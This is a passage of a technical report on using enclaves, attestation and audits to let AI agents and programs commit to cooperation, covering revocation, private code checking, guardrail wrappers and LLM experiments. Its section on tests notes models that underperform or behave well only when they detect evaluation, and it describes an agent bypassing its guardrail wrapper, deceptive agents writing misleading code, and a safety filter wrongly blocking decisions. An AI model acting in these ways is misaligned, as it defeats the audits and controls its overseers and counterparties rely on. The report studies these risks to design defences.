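When someone finds a flaw in a listed program, the other enclaves have to stop accepting it. Zheng and Arden propose that enclaves called revokers maintain lists of withdrawn measurements. Every other enclave regularly fetches the latest list and shuts down if it gets no answer. An operator therefore cannot keep an enclave running on old information by blocking the revoker's messages, but anyone who can block those messages can shut the enclave down.

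Revokers can require a minimum number of requests before they revoke a program, or revoke it automatically on evidence. For example, if someone publishes a private key that should never have left an enclave, a smart contract could check the key and revoke the program. The prototype in Zheng and Arden's paper did not support revokers, but the project's page, *Decent Framework*, lists a later tool that automates revocation with Ethereum smart contracts.

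Decent doesn't allow revokers to be revoked. If two revokers revoked each other, it would be unclear whose decision came first. If a revoker turned out to be malicious, the other enclaves could not tell which of its earlier decisions to keep.

Revocation can itself be a way to cheat. Suppose A's owner gets B's program revoked, and the update reaches A's enclave before B's. A defects, B cooperates, and A gets 5. If the enclaves compare revocation lists before moving, both have the update, so both agents defect and get 1 each. A's owner then gains nothing by getting an honest partner's program revoked.

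### Identifying a program by hash, signer or property

An allowlist can name exact measurements, the people who sign programs, or a property that a program must have. If it requires a property, it usually names an auditor who checks for it. In Apache Teaclave, an open-source computing platform that Chen and Zhang describe, third-party auditors inspect and sign enclaves, which carry the auditors' public keys.

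| What A accepts | Which programs must cooperate with A | What happens after an update | Who can cause A to get 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measurement | Every program on the list | A's owner has to approve the new measurement | Anyone who finds a flaw in a listed program |
| A signer | Everything the signer has signed or will sign | A accepts the new version automatically | The signer, or someone who steals its key |
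| An audited property | Every program that passes the audit | The auditor has to check the new version | A careless or dishonest auditor, or someone who steals its key |

A signer's approval is convenient when the signer has no stake in the game. It offers little protection when each owner signs its own program, because an owner who would gain from defecting can approve a program that defects. Exact measurements suit a small number of valuable deals, where inspecting every version is worth the effort for both owners.

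Checking for a property is the most flexible choice, since A only needs to know that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot looks for a proof of this when it has the other program's code. Zheng and Arden suggest that a verifier could check each new program's source against a formal specification, which would remove the need for a human auditor, but they leave this to future work. The specification would have to cover how the program treats A's program in particular, because a program can be free of bugs, keep every secret and follow its documentation, and still leave A off its list of programs to cooperate with.

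## Verifying a private program without revealing it

An auditor normally has to read a program to check it for a property. Many owners would refuse to allow this, because an agent's negotiating strategy, prompts or model weights can be its owner's most valuable asset. Without the source or the binary, B's owner has only an unfamiliar measurement, which could belong to an honest program or to one that always defects.

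A program in an enclave can examine the code instead. Both owners agree on a public checking program and inspect its source. The checker takes the private program as input, tests it for an agreed property, and outputs only a verdict and the private program's hash. A's owner verifies the checker's quote before handing over the private program, to be sure the checker won't leak it. If the private program is short enough to guess, the checker should hash it together with a long random number.

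*AGAPECert* uses the same arrangement for private data. A company and its regulator approve some code in advance, the code runs on the company's records, and the regulator sees only a result such as "passed". Because the code runs on the company's own machine, the enclave has to prove which code ran but doesn't have to keep the records secret. A's owner could likewise run the checker on their own machine. If the enclave's isolation failed, nobody else would learn A's program, but A's owner might be able to forge the verdict.

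### From the verdict to the copy that plays

A's owner could pass the check with one program and play with another. The simplest way to prevent this is to check and run the program in the same enclave. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Confidential Attestation*, built a system for Intel SGX that works this way:

1. A public program, the bootstrap enclave, starts and attests to its own measurement.
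2. The owner of the private program sends it the binary over an encrypted channel.
3. The bootstrap enclave checks the binary and rejects it if it breaks a rule.
4. If the binary passes, the bootstrap enclave runs that same copy on the other party's data.

The other party sees only the bootstrap enclave's measurement, which is the same whatever private program is inside.

If the check takes hours, the owners may prefer to run it once and reuse the verdict. The checker then signs a statement that links the verdict to the program's hash. Later, a public loader in another enclave hashes the program it receives and runs it only if the hash matches. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) describes a cryptographic version of this step, in which the computers that run a private model stop if the model doesn't match its owner's earlier commitment.

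The hash has to cover any prompts and settings as well as the model's weights. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Microsoft Azure's confidential inference service publishes a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt.

### A property that refers to its own check

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the natural property to check is "cooperates with every program that passes this same check". This is circular, because whether A's program passes depends on which other programs pass, and whether they pass depends on whether A's does.

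The wording also doesn't determine which programs should pass. Given two versions of CliqueBot, a checker that accepts only one satisfies the property, whichever it accepts, because each version cooperates with itself. A checker that accepts both does not, because the two versions defect against each other. A checker that rejects every program also satisfies the property, because there are no accepted programs that could defect.

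The owners can avoid the circle by testing how a program responds to a certificate. Let m be the checker's measurement, which the checker reads from the processor just as CliqueBot reads its own. The private program receives a flag that is on if its opponent has a valid certificate from checker m. The rule is then:

```
Accept a program if it
    cooperates whenever the flag is on, and
    defects whenever the flag is off.
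```

The checker can apply this rule without any information about other programs, so it doesn't need the kind of proof FairBot searches for. Any two accepted programs read the flag as on and cooperate. The pair is in equilibrium because each program cooperates only with programs that always cooperate with it, which is the condition for allowlists.

In effect, the public layer is a CliqueBot that can contain different private programs. Either owner can update the private part without changing the measurement that the other side sees. An attested outer part has to set the flag, because otherwise an operator could turn the flag off and make its own program defect.

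The rule leaves an agent little to hide in the Prisoner's Dilemma itself, because it fixes the move in both cases. It is more useful in a larger deal, where cooperating might mean paying on delivery and keeping the other side's data private. The agent can then keep its pricing strategy secret as long as it follows those terms.

### Checking a binary

Proof-carrying code is an established way to check a program from an untrusted source. The program's producer does the hard work of proving that the program obeys a rule, and the recipient only has to check the proof. Liu and colleagues found the usual form too heavy for SGX, because a proof could be 1,000 times larger than the code and theorem-proving tools struggled with blocks of more than 10,000 instructions.

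The system replaces the formal proof with checks inside the program. A special compiler inserts a short test before each risky instruction, such as a write to memory, and lists every location the program may jump to. The bootstrap enclave follows all the program's paths and confirms that each test is there and that no jump can skip it. Nobody has to trust the compiler, because the enclave rejects any binary with a missing test.

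| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| All output goes through approved channels, encrypted and with an optional limit on its size | Sending data to an outsider, or hiding it in a long result |
| No writes outside the enclave's memory | Copying data to where the operator can read it |
| No changes to the checker's data or to the program's own code | Disabling the tests after passing inspection |
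| Jumps only to listed locations | Skipping a test |
| The program stops after too many interruptions | Some attacks in which the operator interrupts the enclave to infer its data |

In one example, a drug company sends a secret program to search a hospital's records for trial candidates. The hospital can limit the output to a single bit indicating whether any suitable patients exist.

The bootstrap enclave has fewer than 2,000 lines of its own code, plus some libraries. Enforcing all the rules slowed programs by about 20% on average. The paper's abstract gives a maximum overhead of 23%, but one benchmark in the paper ran 39.8% slower.

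These rules stop a program from leaking data but do not cover its moves. Liu and colleagues state that their model does not inspect what the program does, so a program that always defects would pass. They suggest that users could add rules about a program's logic, but they did not build any.

*AGORA* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a checker that accepts a wider range of rules. An untrusted analysis tool attaches claims to a program's instructions, such as "this register now holds a number below 4,194,304". A small trusted program compares each claim with what the instruction does, then writes logical formulas that must hold if the program obeys the rule.

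Suppose the rule is that a program may write only within an 8-gigabyte region. The program writes to an address i + 28 bytes past the region's start, and an earlier branch ensures that i is below 4,194,304. The address is therefore within about 4 megabytes of the start, so the write is allowed. A rule about cooperation could have a similar form, such as requiring the output to be "cooperate" whenever the certificate flag is on. Chen and colleagues tested only two security rules, one that confines a program to its own memory (about 600 lines of code) and one that defends against a particular attack on processors (about 80 lines).

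The part of AGORA that checks binaries has about 5,100 lines of code, but it produces formulas that a solver must then solve. Z3, a widely used solver, has 532,000 lines, and a bug in a solver could lead AGORA to approve a bad program. Chen and colleagues therefore propose paying outsiders to look for violations. Each batch of work includes fake tasks with known violations, to catch anyone who reports "no violation" without looking. They estimate that thoroughly checking a program with 200 functions would cost between $1.18 and $11.05 in basic rewards, depending on how varied the outsiders' methods are. They built only part of this reward system.

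AGORA does not keep programs secret, because it publishes the approved binaries and gives outsiders formulas derived from the code. A private version could run the solver inside the enclave, but both owners would then have to trust all of the solver's code.

### What no checker can decide

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits every checker of this kind. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

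No checker can determine for every program whether it will cooperate. Any program T can be turned into a new program that runs T to the end and then cooperates. The new program cooperates only if T stops, so a perfect checker for cooperation could also determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

A time limit removes this obstacle in principle. If a program that runs too long counts as defecting, the checker can run it on every possible input and look at the results. But a program that reads a single 32-byte message has 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs, so the checker could not finish in practice.

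The theorem still allows a checker that never approves a bad program but rejects some good ones. In the payoffs used here, rejecting an honest program lowers its owner's payoff from 3 to 1, while approving a defector can lower its partner's from 3 to 0. AGORA rejects code it cannot verify. It could not verify about 70 functions in one benchmark program, mainly because the analysis tool's description of some instructions was incomplete. One solver also ran out of time on a function with 63,049 instructions.

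An honest owner can make approval more likely by writing the program in a restricted language. Tennenholtz's language has no loops, so every program written in it stops, and Liu and colleagues' compiler produces binaries that are easy to inspect. The owner may have to rewrite existing software to meet such restrictions.

None of this helps much with a neural network. The same code runs the network whether its weights make the agent honest or dishonest, and nobody knows how to write a short logical description of weights that make an agent cooperate. Owners of such agents have to rely on testing them or controlling their output.

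### Tests tied to a hash

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to test a secret model with secret questions:

1. The model's owner and the auditor each verify the enclave's attestation and send it their encrypted files.
2. The enclave runs the auditor's test code on the model and produces one overall result.
3. It attests to the result together with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes this statement in a public log.
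4. When users later want to use the model, another enclave loads it and stops if its hash differs from the one in the log.
5. That enclave attests to each reply, linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

The last step gives a user evidence to show a regulator if the audited model misbehaves. Two owners could use such evidence to make a defector forfeit a deposit.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It was slow because these enclaves had no access to a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU produced 202 per second at $0.12. The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 comes from comparing an ordinary processor with a GPU, without the enclave.

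Protected GPUs should reduce this overhead considerably. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports an overhead below 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on such hardware, and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) nevertheless considers it impractical to run all of a large model's training or inference in TEEs, because of both memory limits and speed. It proposes that the provider commit to the steps of its computation so that an auditor can check a sample of them. Such an audit could expose a cheat after the game, so it would deter cheating only if there were a penalty.

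Schnabl and colleagues also let an owner audit a compressed model and deploy the full one. The enclave attests that the compressed model was derived from the full one, but the two can behave differently. In their tests, the compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model. An owner might even look for a model that cooperates when compressed and defects at full precision. An audit of a strategic agent should therefore test the exact version that will play.

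### Passing the test and then defecting

A finite set of tests can miss rare defections. Suppose a program defects in the most valuable 1% of deals, and the checker tests it on 500 deals drawn at random from the same distribution. The program passes only if none of the 500 falls in that 1%, which has a probability of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If it defects in only 0.1% of deals, it passes about 61% of the time.

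Even a 0.7% chance is unsafe if the owner of the first program can retry without penalty. With a fresh sample each time, the owner would have a better than even chance of getting a certificate within 106 attempts. AGAPECert lets data owners run the approved code as often as they like without telling the regulator, which would be unsafe here. The checker could instead require a deposit for each attempt and record every attempt in a public log before drawing the tests.

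Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train a program on the answers. But if the checker runs on A's own machine, the questions stay secret only if A's owner cannot break the enclave's isolation. Secret questions also make it harder for A's owner to judge whether the test is fair.

A program may also detect that it is being tested. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform during evaluations. A program could behave well only when a deal looks artificial or when less than a million dollars is at stake. The tests therefore have to resemble real deals in every way the program can observe, including their size. This is difficult to confirm when the program is a language model that reads long messages.

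### A public wrapper around a private agent

A public program can control what a private agent is able to do instead of predicting what it will do. Jin, Duan and colleagues built such a program, a wrapper around the agent, in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). The enclave measures the wrapper at launch and loads the private agent afterwards. All the agent's inputs, outputs and uses of software tools pass through the wrapper, which applies a public safety filter called a guardrail. For each reply, the wrapper obtains a fresh quote that covers a hash of the user's message and the reply.

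Jin and colleagues tested the wrapper with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Nitro Enclaves. Running in the enclave made the replies and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower, and each quote took another tenth of a second. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic one, mainly because the enclave has to keep all its software in memory. When the researchers altered the guardrail's code, the quote or the reply, verification detected every change.

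They warn that a valid quote shows that the guardrail ran, not that the agent is safe:

- **The guardrail makes mistakes.** Llama Guard 3, a model that screens for harmful content, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in their tests. Another guardrail, which checks facts by searching the web, caught 81% of false statements.
- **The developer can practise against it.** The guardrail is public, so a dishonest developer can look for harmful replies that get past it.
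- **The agent may escape the wrapper.** If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts from the developer and no executable code.
- **Outside services remain outside.** Their agent used GPT-5.1 through an external service. The wrapper can prove that it contacted the genuine service, but the user still has to trust that service.

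They recommend that users insist on guardrails that researchers have tested and that the wider community regards as good practice.

The errors matter less if the wrapper enforces a simple rule. Llama Guard has to judge the meaning of a message, whereas a wrapper for the Prisoner's Dilemma only has to check a certificate and send a payment. The wrapper can hold the payment key itself and pay every certified partner, whatever the agent outputs. The agent could then be a neural network that nobody understands, because it would have no way to defect.

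This works only for moves that a few lines of code can recognise, such as spending above a limit or paying an unapproved account. To enforce a promise to give honest advice or negotiate in good faith, the wrapper would need to evaluate what the agent says, probably with another model that makes its own mistakes.

### How much a verdict reveals

Each yes-or-no verdict can reveal up to one bit about the private program. This is harmless for a single fixed question, but if B's owner can keep choosing new questions, they can find a secret by binary search, just as A's owner could find B's minimum price by rewinding an enclave.

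The owners can prevent this by fixing the property in advance and issuing one certificate per program. Every partner then learns the same single bit. A numerical score needs more care, because a dishonest auditor could write test code that hides pieces of the model in the score's digits. Rounding the score or reducing it to pass or fail limits how much can leak this way. The time a check takes can also reveal information, so the checker should release every verdict after the same delay.

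Playing the game also reveals information. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that users might still extract a model through their prompts, even though the enclave protects its weights. Allen and colleagues cite an estimate that stealing one layer of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through ordinary queries would cost about $8,000. That attack used the model's detailed outputs. An agent that answers only "accept" or "reject" would reveal far less, but it would still leak a little information in every negotiation.

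Limiting queries per partner would slow the leak further, but a partner can evade the limit by using several identities. Allen and colleagues suggest requiring proof of identity from an existing source, such as a bank's website, and checking it inside an enclave. The enclave could then enforce a limit for each person without revealing that person's identity to the agent's owner.

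## Experiments with language-model agents shown code or attestations

CliqueBot cooperates after a successful check because its code requires it to. A language model given the same result may ignore or misread it, and may also accept a false one. Attestation therefore helps language-model agents only if they respond to it sensibly.

### The attestation experiment

*Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested this with the NDAI sale of an invention, where a mediator enclave deletes everything if the two sides' agents don't reach a deal. In theory, a seller's agent should reveal the whole invention inside such an enclave and nothing outside one. But a model can't observe the machine it runs on, so it must rely on the text it receives.

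In each run, a prompt explained the NDAI theory to the seller's agent and asked it to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of a leak. The buyer's agent then asked for the invention's full technical details. The prompt described one of four situations:

1. The agent is not in a TEE, and others may keep or leak its messages.
2. The agent is in a TEE that erases failed negotiations.
3. The agent is in the same TEE and must call a verification tool before replying. The tool reports a valid Intel TDX quote with a matching measurement.
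4. The prompt is the same as in the third situation, but the tool reports a failed attestation.

Ten models each acted as seller for ten inventions, five times in each situation, which makes 2,000 runs. A judge model compared every reply with a list of the invention's secret details and scored disclosure from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The mean scores were:

| Seller's model | Told no TEE | Told TEE | TEE and passing attestation | TEE and failing attestation |
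|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.453 | 0.006 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 |
| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
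| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| All ten | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

The unverified claim raised average disclosure by 0.142, and the passing attestation added only 0.023. The second increase was small because large changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Seven models disclosed more after a passing attestation than after the claim alone, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 disclosed less. Without GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average would have risen from 0.39 to 0.54. After a failing attestation, all ten models disclosed less than when told there was no TEE.

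These differences could cost an owner a lot of money. In the earlier example of an $8 million invention, the seller earned $2.4 million more by disclosing everything in an enclave than it could have earned alone. If the score measures the share of the invention's value that the agent reveals, the average reply after a passing attestation would earn the seller about $1.1 million of that gain, and GPT-5.2's would earn $2.2 million. But GPT-5.2 also scored 0.437 after a failing attestation, and a buyer who took that much without paying would cost the seller about $1.4 million.

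### Weaknesses of the design

Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models "can reliably detect danger signals but cannot reliably verify safety". The evidence that they cannot reliably verify safety is weaker than it looks, because the third situation differs from the second in two ways. The model receives a passing result and is also ordered to verify its environment, and the order itself may make it more cautious.

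The third and fourth situations share a prompt and differ only in the tool's answer, so they make a cleaner comparison. All ten models disclosed more after a pass than after a failure, by 0.38 on average, though many stayed guarded even after a pass.

At least half the replies from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed nothing after a passing attestation. Distrust could explain this, but the models might also have reported the result of the check and left the details for a later message, which the experiment would have missed because it scored only one reply per run. Kimi K2.5's smaller drop could be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap.

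Claude Opus 4.6 was both the judge and one of the ten sellers. A consistent bias in its scoring could distort comparisons between models, but would matter little when comparing one model across situations.

Bottazzi and Park also treat disclosure as a sign that a model believes its environment is secure. But an agent might believe this and still withhold details as a bargaining tactic, or it might disclose freely without thinking much about security, as GPT-5.2's score of 0.587 without a TEE suggests.

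No run took place in a real TEE, and the tool returned a prewritten answer. This saved money and allowed the replies to be scored, since nobody outside a real NDAI enclave could have read them. A genuine tool would give a model much the same text, so its replies would probably be similar. However, seven models disclosed more because of a fabricated attestation, and an operator who controls an agent's inputs could fabricate one too.

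Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models. The ten tested models differ so much that their results are a poor guide to how a new one would behave.

### The Diplomacy trial

The experiment followed an earlier trial with Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then submit secret orders that may break them. Bottazzi and Park expected language-model players to form more alliances if an NDAI arrangement kept their plans secret whenever they failed to agree on a pact. The protected players instead formed fewer and weaker alliances, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly than players who negotiated in the ordinary way.

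The paper gives no figures for this comparison. Its authors suspect that the players did not recognise the protection, so they went on to test recognition directly. Alternatively, the extra procedure may have discouraged players from talking, or players may have feared betrayal more than leaks, and confidentiality does not prevent betrayal.

### Reading an opponent's program

If A's owner publishes source code along with the quote, B's agent has to work out what the code will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested language models on this task with 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

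The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and gave the classes meaningless names. It was still right 84% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by name. Models made more mistakes on programs that randomise.

An error rate of 12% is high for an agent that pays out based on its reading, and real opponents would probably raise it. The test programs came from a public library, and their authors had no reason to mislead a reader. A dishonest owner could write many disguised defectors and try them on a copy of B's model until one passed. Comparing measurements avoids this weakness because it involves no interpretation.

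Reading code also helps an agent find the most profitable reply to it. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), language models played against fixed programs, which the researchers either showed them or hid. On a scale where 1 is the best possible reply (though luck can push a score higher), GPT-5.4 averaged 0.81 against hidden programs and 1.02 against visible ones in five small games. The confidence intervals overlap slightly. Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model, averaged 0.53 either way. Program equilibrium assumes that each owner would find any profitable deviation, so more capable models fit the theory better, but they are also more dangerous to anyone who publishes an exploitable program.

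### Writing programs for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write Python programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds each. A program could read its opponent's current source while running. Between stages, each agent saw the other's last program and the results, and rewrote its own.

The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used here (5, 3, 1 and 0), and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins. Any coin is worth a point to whoever takes it, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player two points. The researchers gave the agents three kinds of instructions:

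- **Payoff-maximising** agents tried only to score as many points as possible.
- **Cooperative** agents also tried to maximise their payoff, but without deceiving or exploiting the opponent.
- **Deceptive** agents could mislead the opponent, including through the way they wrote their code.

The other two types exploited the cooperative agents, though the researchers describe the exploitation as moderate. Deceptive agents did not score much more than their opponents. They made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only type that regularly wrote code meant to mislead, according to GPT-4o, which classified the programs.

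The researchers also simulated a population in which agent types that earn above-average payoffs become more common. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximisers always took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could end up either all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on the starting mix.

These results provide little evidence about one-shot program equilibrium, because with ten rounds to play, a program can cooperate by copying its opponent's previous move, without needing the source code. The agents noticed this, and their programs used the opponent's code much less after the first stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler, mostly variants of tit for tat. Between stages, the agents still used the visible code to plan their next programs.

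Duclaux and colleagues isolated the effect of transparency more cleanly, but they used formal programs instead of language models. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, giving programs more information about each other increased both the cooperation possible in equilibrium and the cooperation that emerged in a simulated population.

### Language models in one-shot games

Without a way to commit, recent models rarely cooperate when they play only once. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. The models averaged 0.07 on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

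The models did much better with a mediator that could play for them. Each model proposed a mediator, the models voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to delegate its move to the winner. The average rose to 0.70. It was 0.80 with contracts that made players pay each other depending on their moves. When the researchers simulated a population that shifts towards the better-performing models, the average came close to 1 with either mediators or contracts, and fell to 0.02 in games without any mechanism.

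In the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about trust, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The weakest model, GPT-4o, averaged only 0.24 with a mediator. It sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but picked a random move to "stay unpredictable".

The rules of the experiment guaranteed that the mediator would follow its published plan, so the models did not have to assess evidence that it would. With an attested mediator, they might have to decide whether to believe the attestation. Tewolde and colleagues leave games with visible source code to future work.

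### Strategies written in plain language

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces source code with short strategy descriptions in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the recipient or keeps them all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' descriptions and applies the dictator's strategy.

Each of nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself. The dictator shared in 55 of the 81 decisions. When both players used one of the seven strategies that took account of the other player's document, the dictator shared in 42 of 49 decisions. The strategy that always keeps everything came last, because only the strategy that always shares gave it anything. The winner, Mirror, shares exactly when the recipient would share with it.

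Mirror's rule allows two copies of it either to both share or to both keep everything, so it doesn't determine which they do. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because a theorem guarantees that each finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Here the model simply chose to share, which Glass calls "a disposition of the arena, not a property of any strategy".

The outcome depends on which model interprets the documents. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. If two enclaves used different models, one of these disagreements could make A share while B keeps everything, even though both owners wrote honest documents. Owners could avoid this by requiring the same model on both sides and including it in the measurement. Claude Fable 5's safety filter also wrongly blocked eight decisions, so another model had to make them. An enclave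 that relies on a model needs a fallback move for such cases.

Having a model interpret the documents avoids CliqueBot's fragility, because rewording a document need not change the decision. It also lets a strategy respond to what it reads about its opponent, which human programmers have found hard to achieve. Glass describes a 2013 tournament between ordinary programs that could read each other's source, where the top three ignored the source and played randomly. But the experiment's nine documents stated their rules plainly, and its tournament banned secret signals between strategies. It did not test documents written to manipulate the interpreter, which an owner with money at stake would have reason to try.

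### Checking the quote in fixed code

An owner can have ordinary code check a quote instead of relying on a model's judgement. In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) built a system that uses code for only part of the checking. Its agents identify themselves with signed credentials. Software tools verify the signatures, but a language model follows the procedure given in its prompt and decides whether to trust the other agent.

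The researchers gave the model this role because it can interpret claims in ordinary language and adapt the procedure, for example by authenticating only one side when that seems appropriate. An attacker might exploit the same flexibility to get the model to skip a check. The researchers found the system feasible but reported limitations when the model handled the security procedures alone.

Other designs take the procedure away from the model. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a separate component called a kernel holds each agent's private keys and carries out mutual attestation. Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), measures the model, its data, the agent's policy and the result, and puts them in a report the user can verify. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), Omega's agents also include an attested identity in their messages, so that others can verify the sender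 before working with it.

For the sale of an invention, fixed code could work as follows:

1. The inventor's own software checks the enclave's quote before sending anything.
2. If the check fails, it stops, and the seller's agent never receives the invention.
3. If the check succeeds, it encrypts the invention so that only that enclave can read it.
4. Fixed code inside the enclave decrypts the invention, starts the seller's agent and later carries out the deal or the deletion.

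An operator could still run the seller's agent on an ordinary computer, tell it that it is in a TEE and fake a passing attestation. The operator would gain nothing, because the agent would have no invention to reveal. This would be true even of GPT-5.2, which disclosed 0.437 after a failing attestation.

When two enclaves deal with each other, the measured handshake code in each can keep all messages from the model until the check succeeds.

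### What fixed code leaves to the model

The seller's agent may still withhold the invention after a successful check. The prompt in the NDAI experiment told the agent to weigh the risk of a leak, and many models remained cautious. An owner who has verified the enclave could tell the agent to reveal everything. Bottazzi and Park did not test such an instruction, but they suggest fine-tuning and better ways of presenting evidence as remedies. Fixed code could also give the invention to the buyer's agent itself and leave only the price to the seller's agent.

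In the Prisoner's Dilemma, public code wrapped around the model can choose the move itself, but most real deals require the model to make some judgments. In the sale of an invention, for example, the buyer's agent has to value the invention while reading messages from an agent that is trying to get a high price. The seller's agent can run exactly the program that its measurement identifies and still persuade the buyer's agent to overpay, up to the buyer's budget.

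## Confidential smart contract platforms in operation

Confidential smart contract platforms, which run blockchain contracts inside enclaves, have held real money since Secret Network opened to the public in 2020. *SGXonerated* (Jean-Louis, Li and colleagues, 2024) put the market value of Secret's tokens, including those brought over from other blockchains, at about $200 million in February 2023. The experiments with language models, by contrast, used prewritten attestations and involved no money.

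### What the blockchain and the enclaves contribute

A blockchain keeps running when some of its operators stop, because many machines hold copies of its data. But that data is public, and computation is expensive. *Ekiden* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that adding two numbers a million times in an Ethereum contract cost $26.55 in August 2017. An enclave can compute on private data at close to normal speed, but its operator can switch it off or load an old state.

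Confidential smart contract platforms divide the work between a blockchain and enclaves. The blockchain lets anyone submit inputs, puts them in order and stores each contract's encrypted state. The enclaves decrypt the inputs, run the contract and return attested results.

| Weakness of a lone enclave | What the blockchain adds |
|---|---|
| Its operator can restart it from an old state | Each update includes a hash of the state it started from, and the chain rejects it if a newer state exists |
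| It may have no trusted clock | Block numbers give all parties the same deadlines |
| Its operator can ignore a request | The user can send the request to another enclave, which loads the same state from the chain |
| A party can stop halfway through a deal | The chain holds a deposit, which the party loses if it misses a deadline |

The remedy for ignored requests needs several enclaves with different operators. For a service with only one operator, *AQUAREUM* lets a user post the ignored request to a public contract. Everyone can then see whether the operator answers, and the contract can automatically penalize an operator who doesn't.

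### Ekiden step by step

The Oasis platform grew out of a research design called Ekiden. Ekiden's consensus nodes maintain the blockchain and need no special hardware. Its compute nodes run contracts in enclaves, and a committee of compute nodes manages the keys.

1. A developer sends a contract's code to a compute node. An enclave there loads the code, gets keys from the committee, and publishes the code with an encrypted initial state, a public key for inputs and an attestation.
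2. A user encrypts an input with that public key and sends it to a compute node.
3. The node fetches the latest encrypted state from the blockchain and loads it into an enclave with the input.
4. The enclave gets the decryption keys from the committee and runs the contract, which produces an output and a new state.
5. The enclave encrypts the output with a fresh key and sends it to the user, who confirms receipt.
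6. The enclave sends the new encrypted state to the blockchain. The consensus nodes check its attestation and accept it if it follows from the latest state.
7. Once the enclave has proof that the chain accepted the new state, it gives the user the key to the output.

The last three steps prevent an operator from rerunning a contract until they get a result they like, because nobody can read the output until the chain has accepted the new state. If the enclave updated the state before sending the output and then crashed, the user might never get the output. In Ekiden, the user already has the encrypted output when the state is updated, and another enclave can get the output's key from the committee.

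The proof in step 7 is simple on a blockchain where known validators sign each block, because the enclave only has to check their signatures. On a chain secured by computational puzzles, the enclave also needs a time limit to rule out a fake chain built in private. The enclave reads a clock at time t₁ and issues a random number that has to appear on the chain with the update. It reads the clock again at t₂, when the proof arrives, and accepts the proof only if

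t₂ − t₁ < n × τ × ε,

where n is the number of blocks that confirm the update, τ is the normal time between blocks, and ε allows for slow periods. Delaying the first clock reading doesn't help an attacker, because it leaves less time to build the fake chain.

Cheng and colleagues calculate that with n = 80 and ε = 1.6, an attacker with a quarter of the network's computing power would need about 2¹¹² hash computations to forge a proof. The enclave would wrongly reject an honest proof about once in 500,000 attempts. But at Bitcoin's rate of one block every ten minutes, an honest user would wait more than 13 hours for the output. Oasis and Secret use signed blocks, which avoid this delay.

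Giving many enclaves a copy of a contract's key protects against losing it but creates more places it can leak from. Ekiden splits the long-term key among the members of a committee, so an attacker has to break several of their enclaves to get it. Compute nodes receive only short-term keys, and the committee limits how many each machine can request.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma contract with deposits

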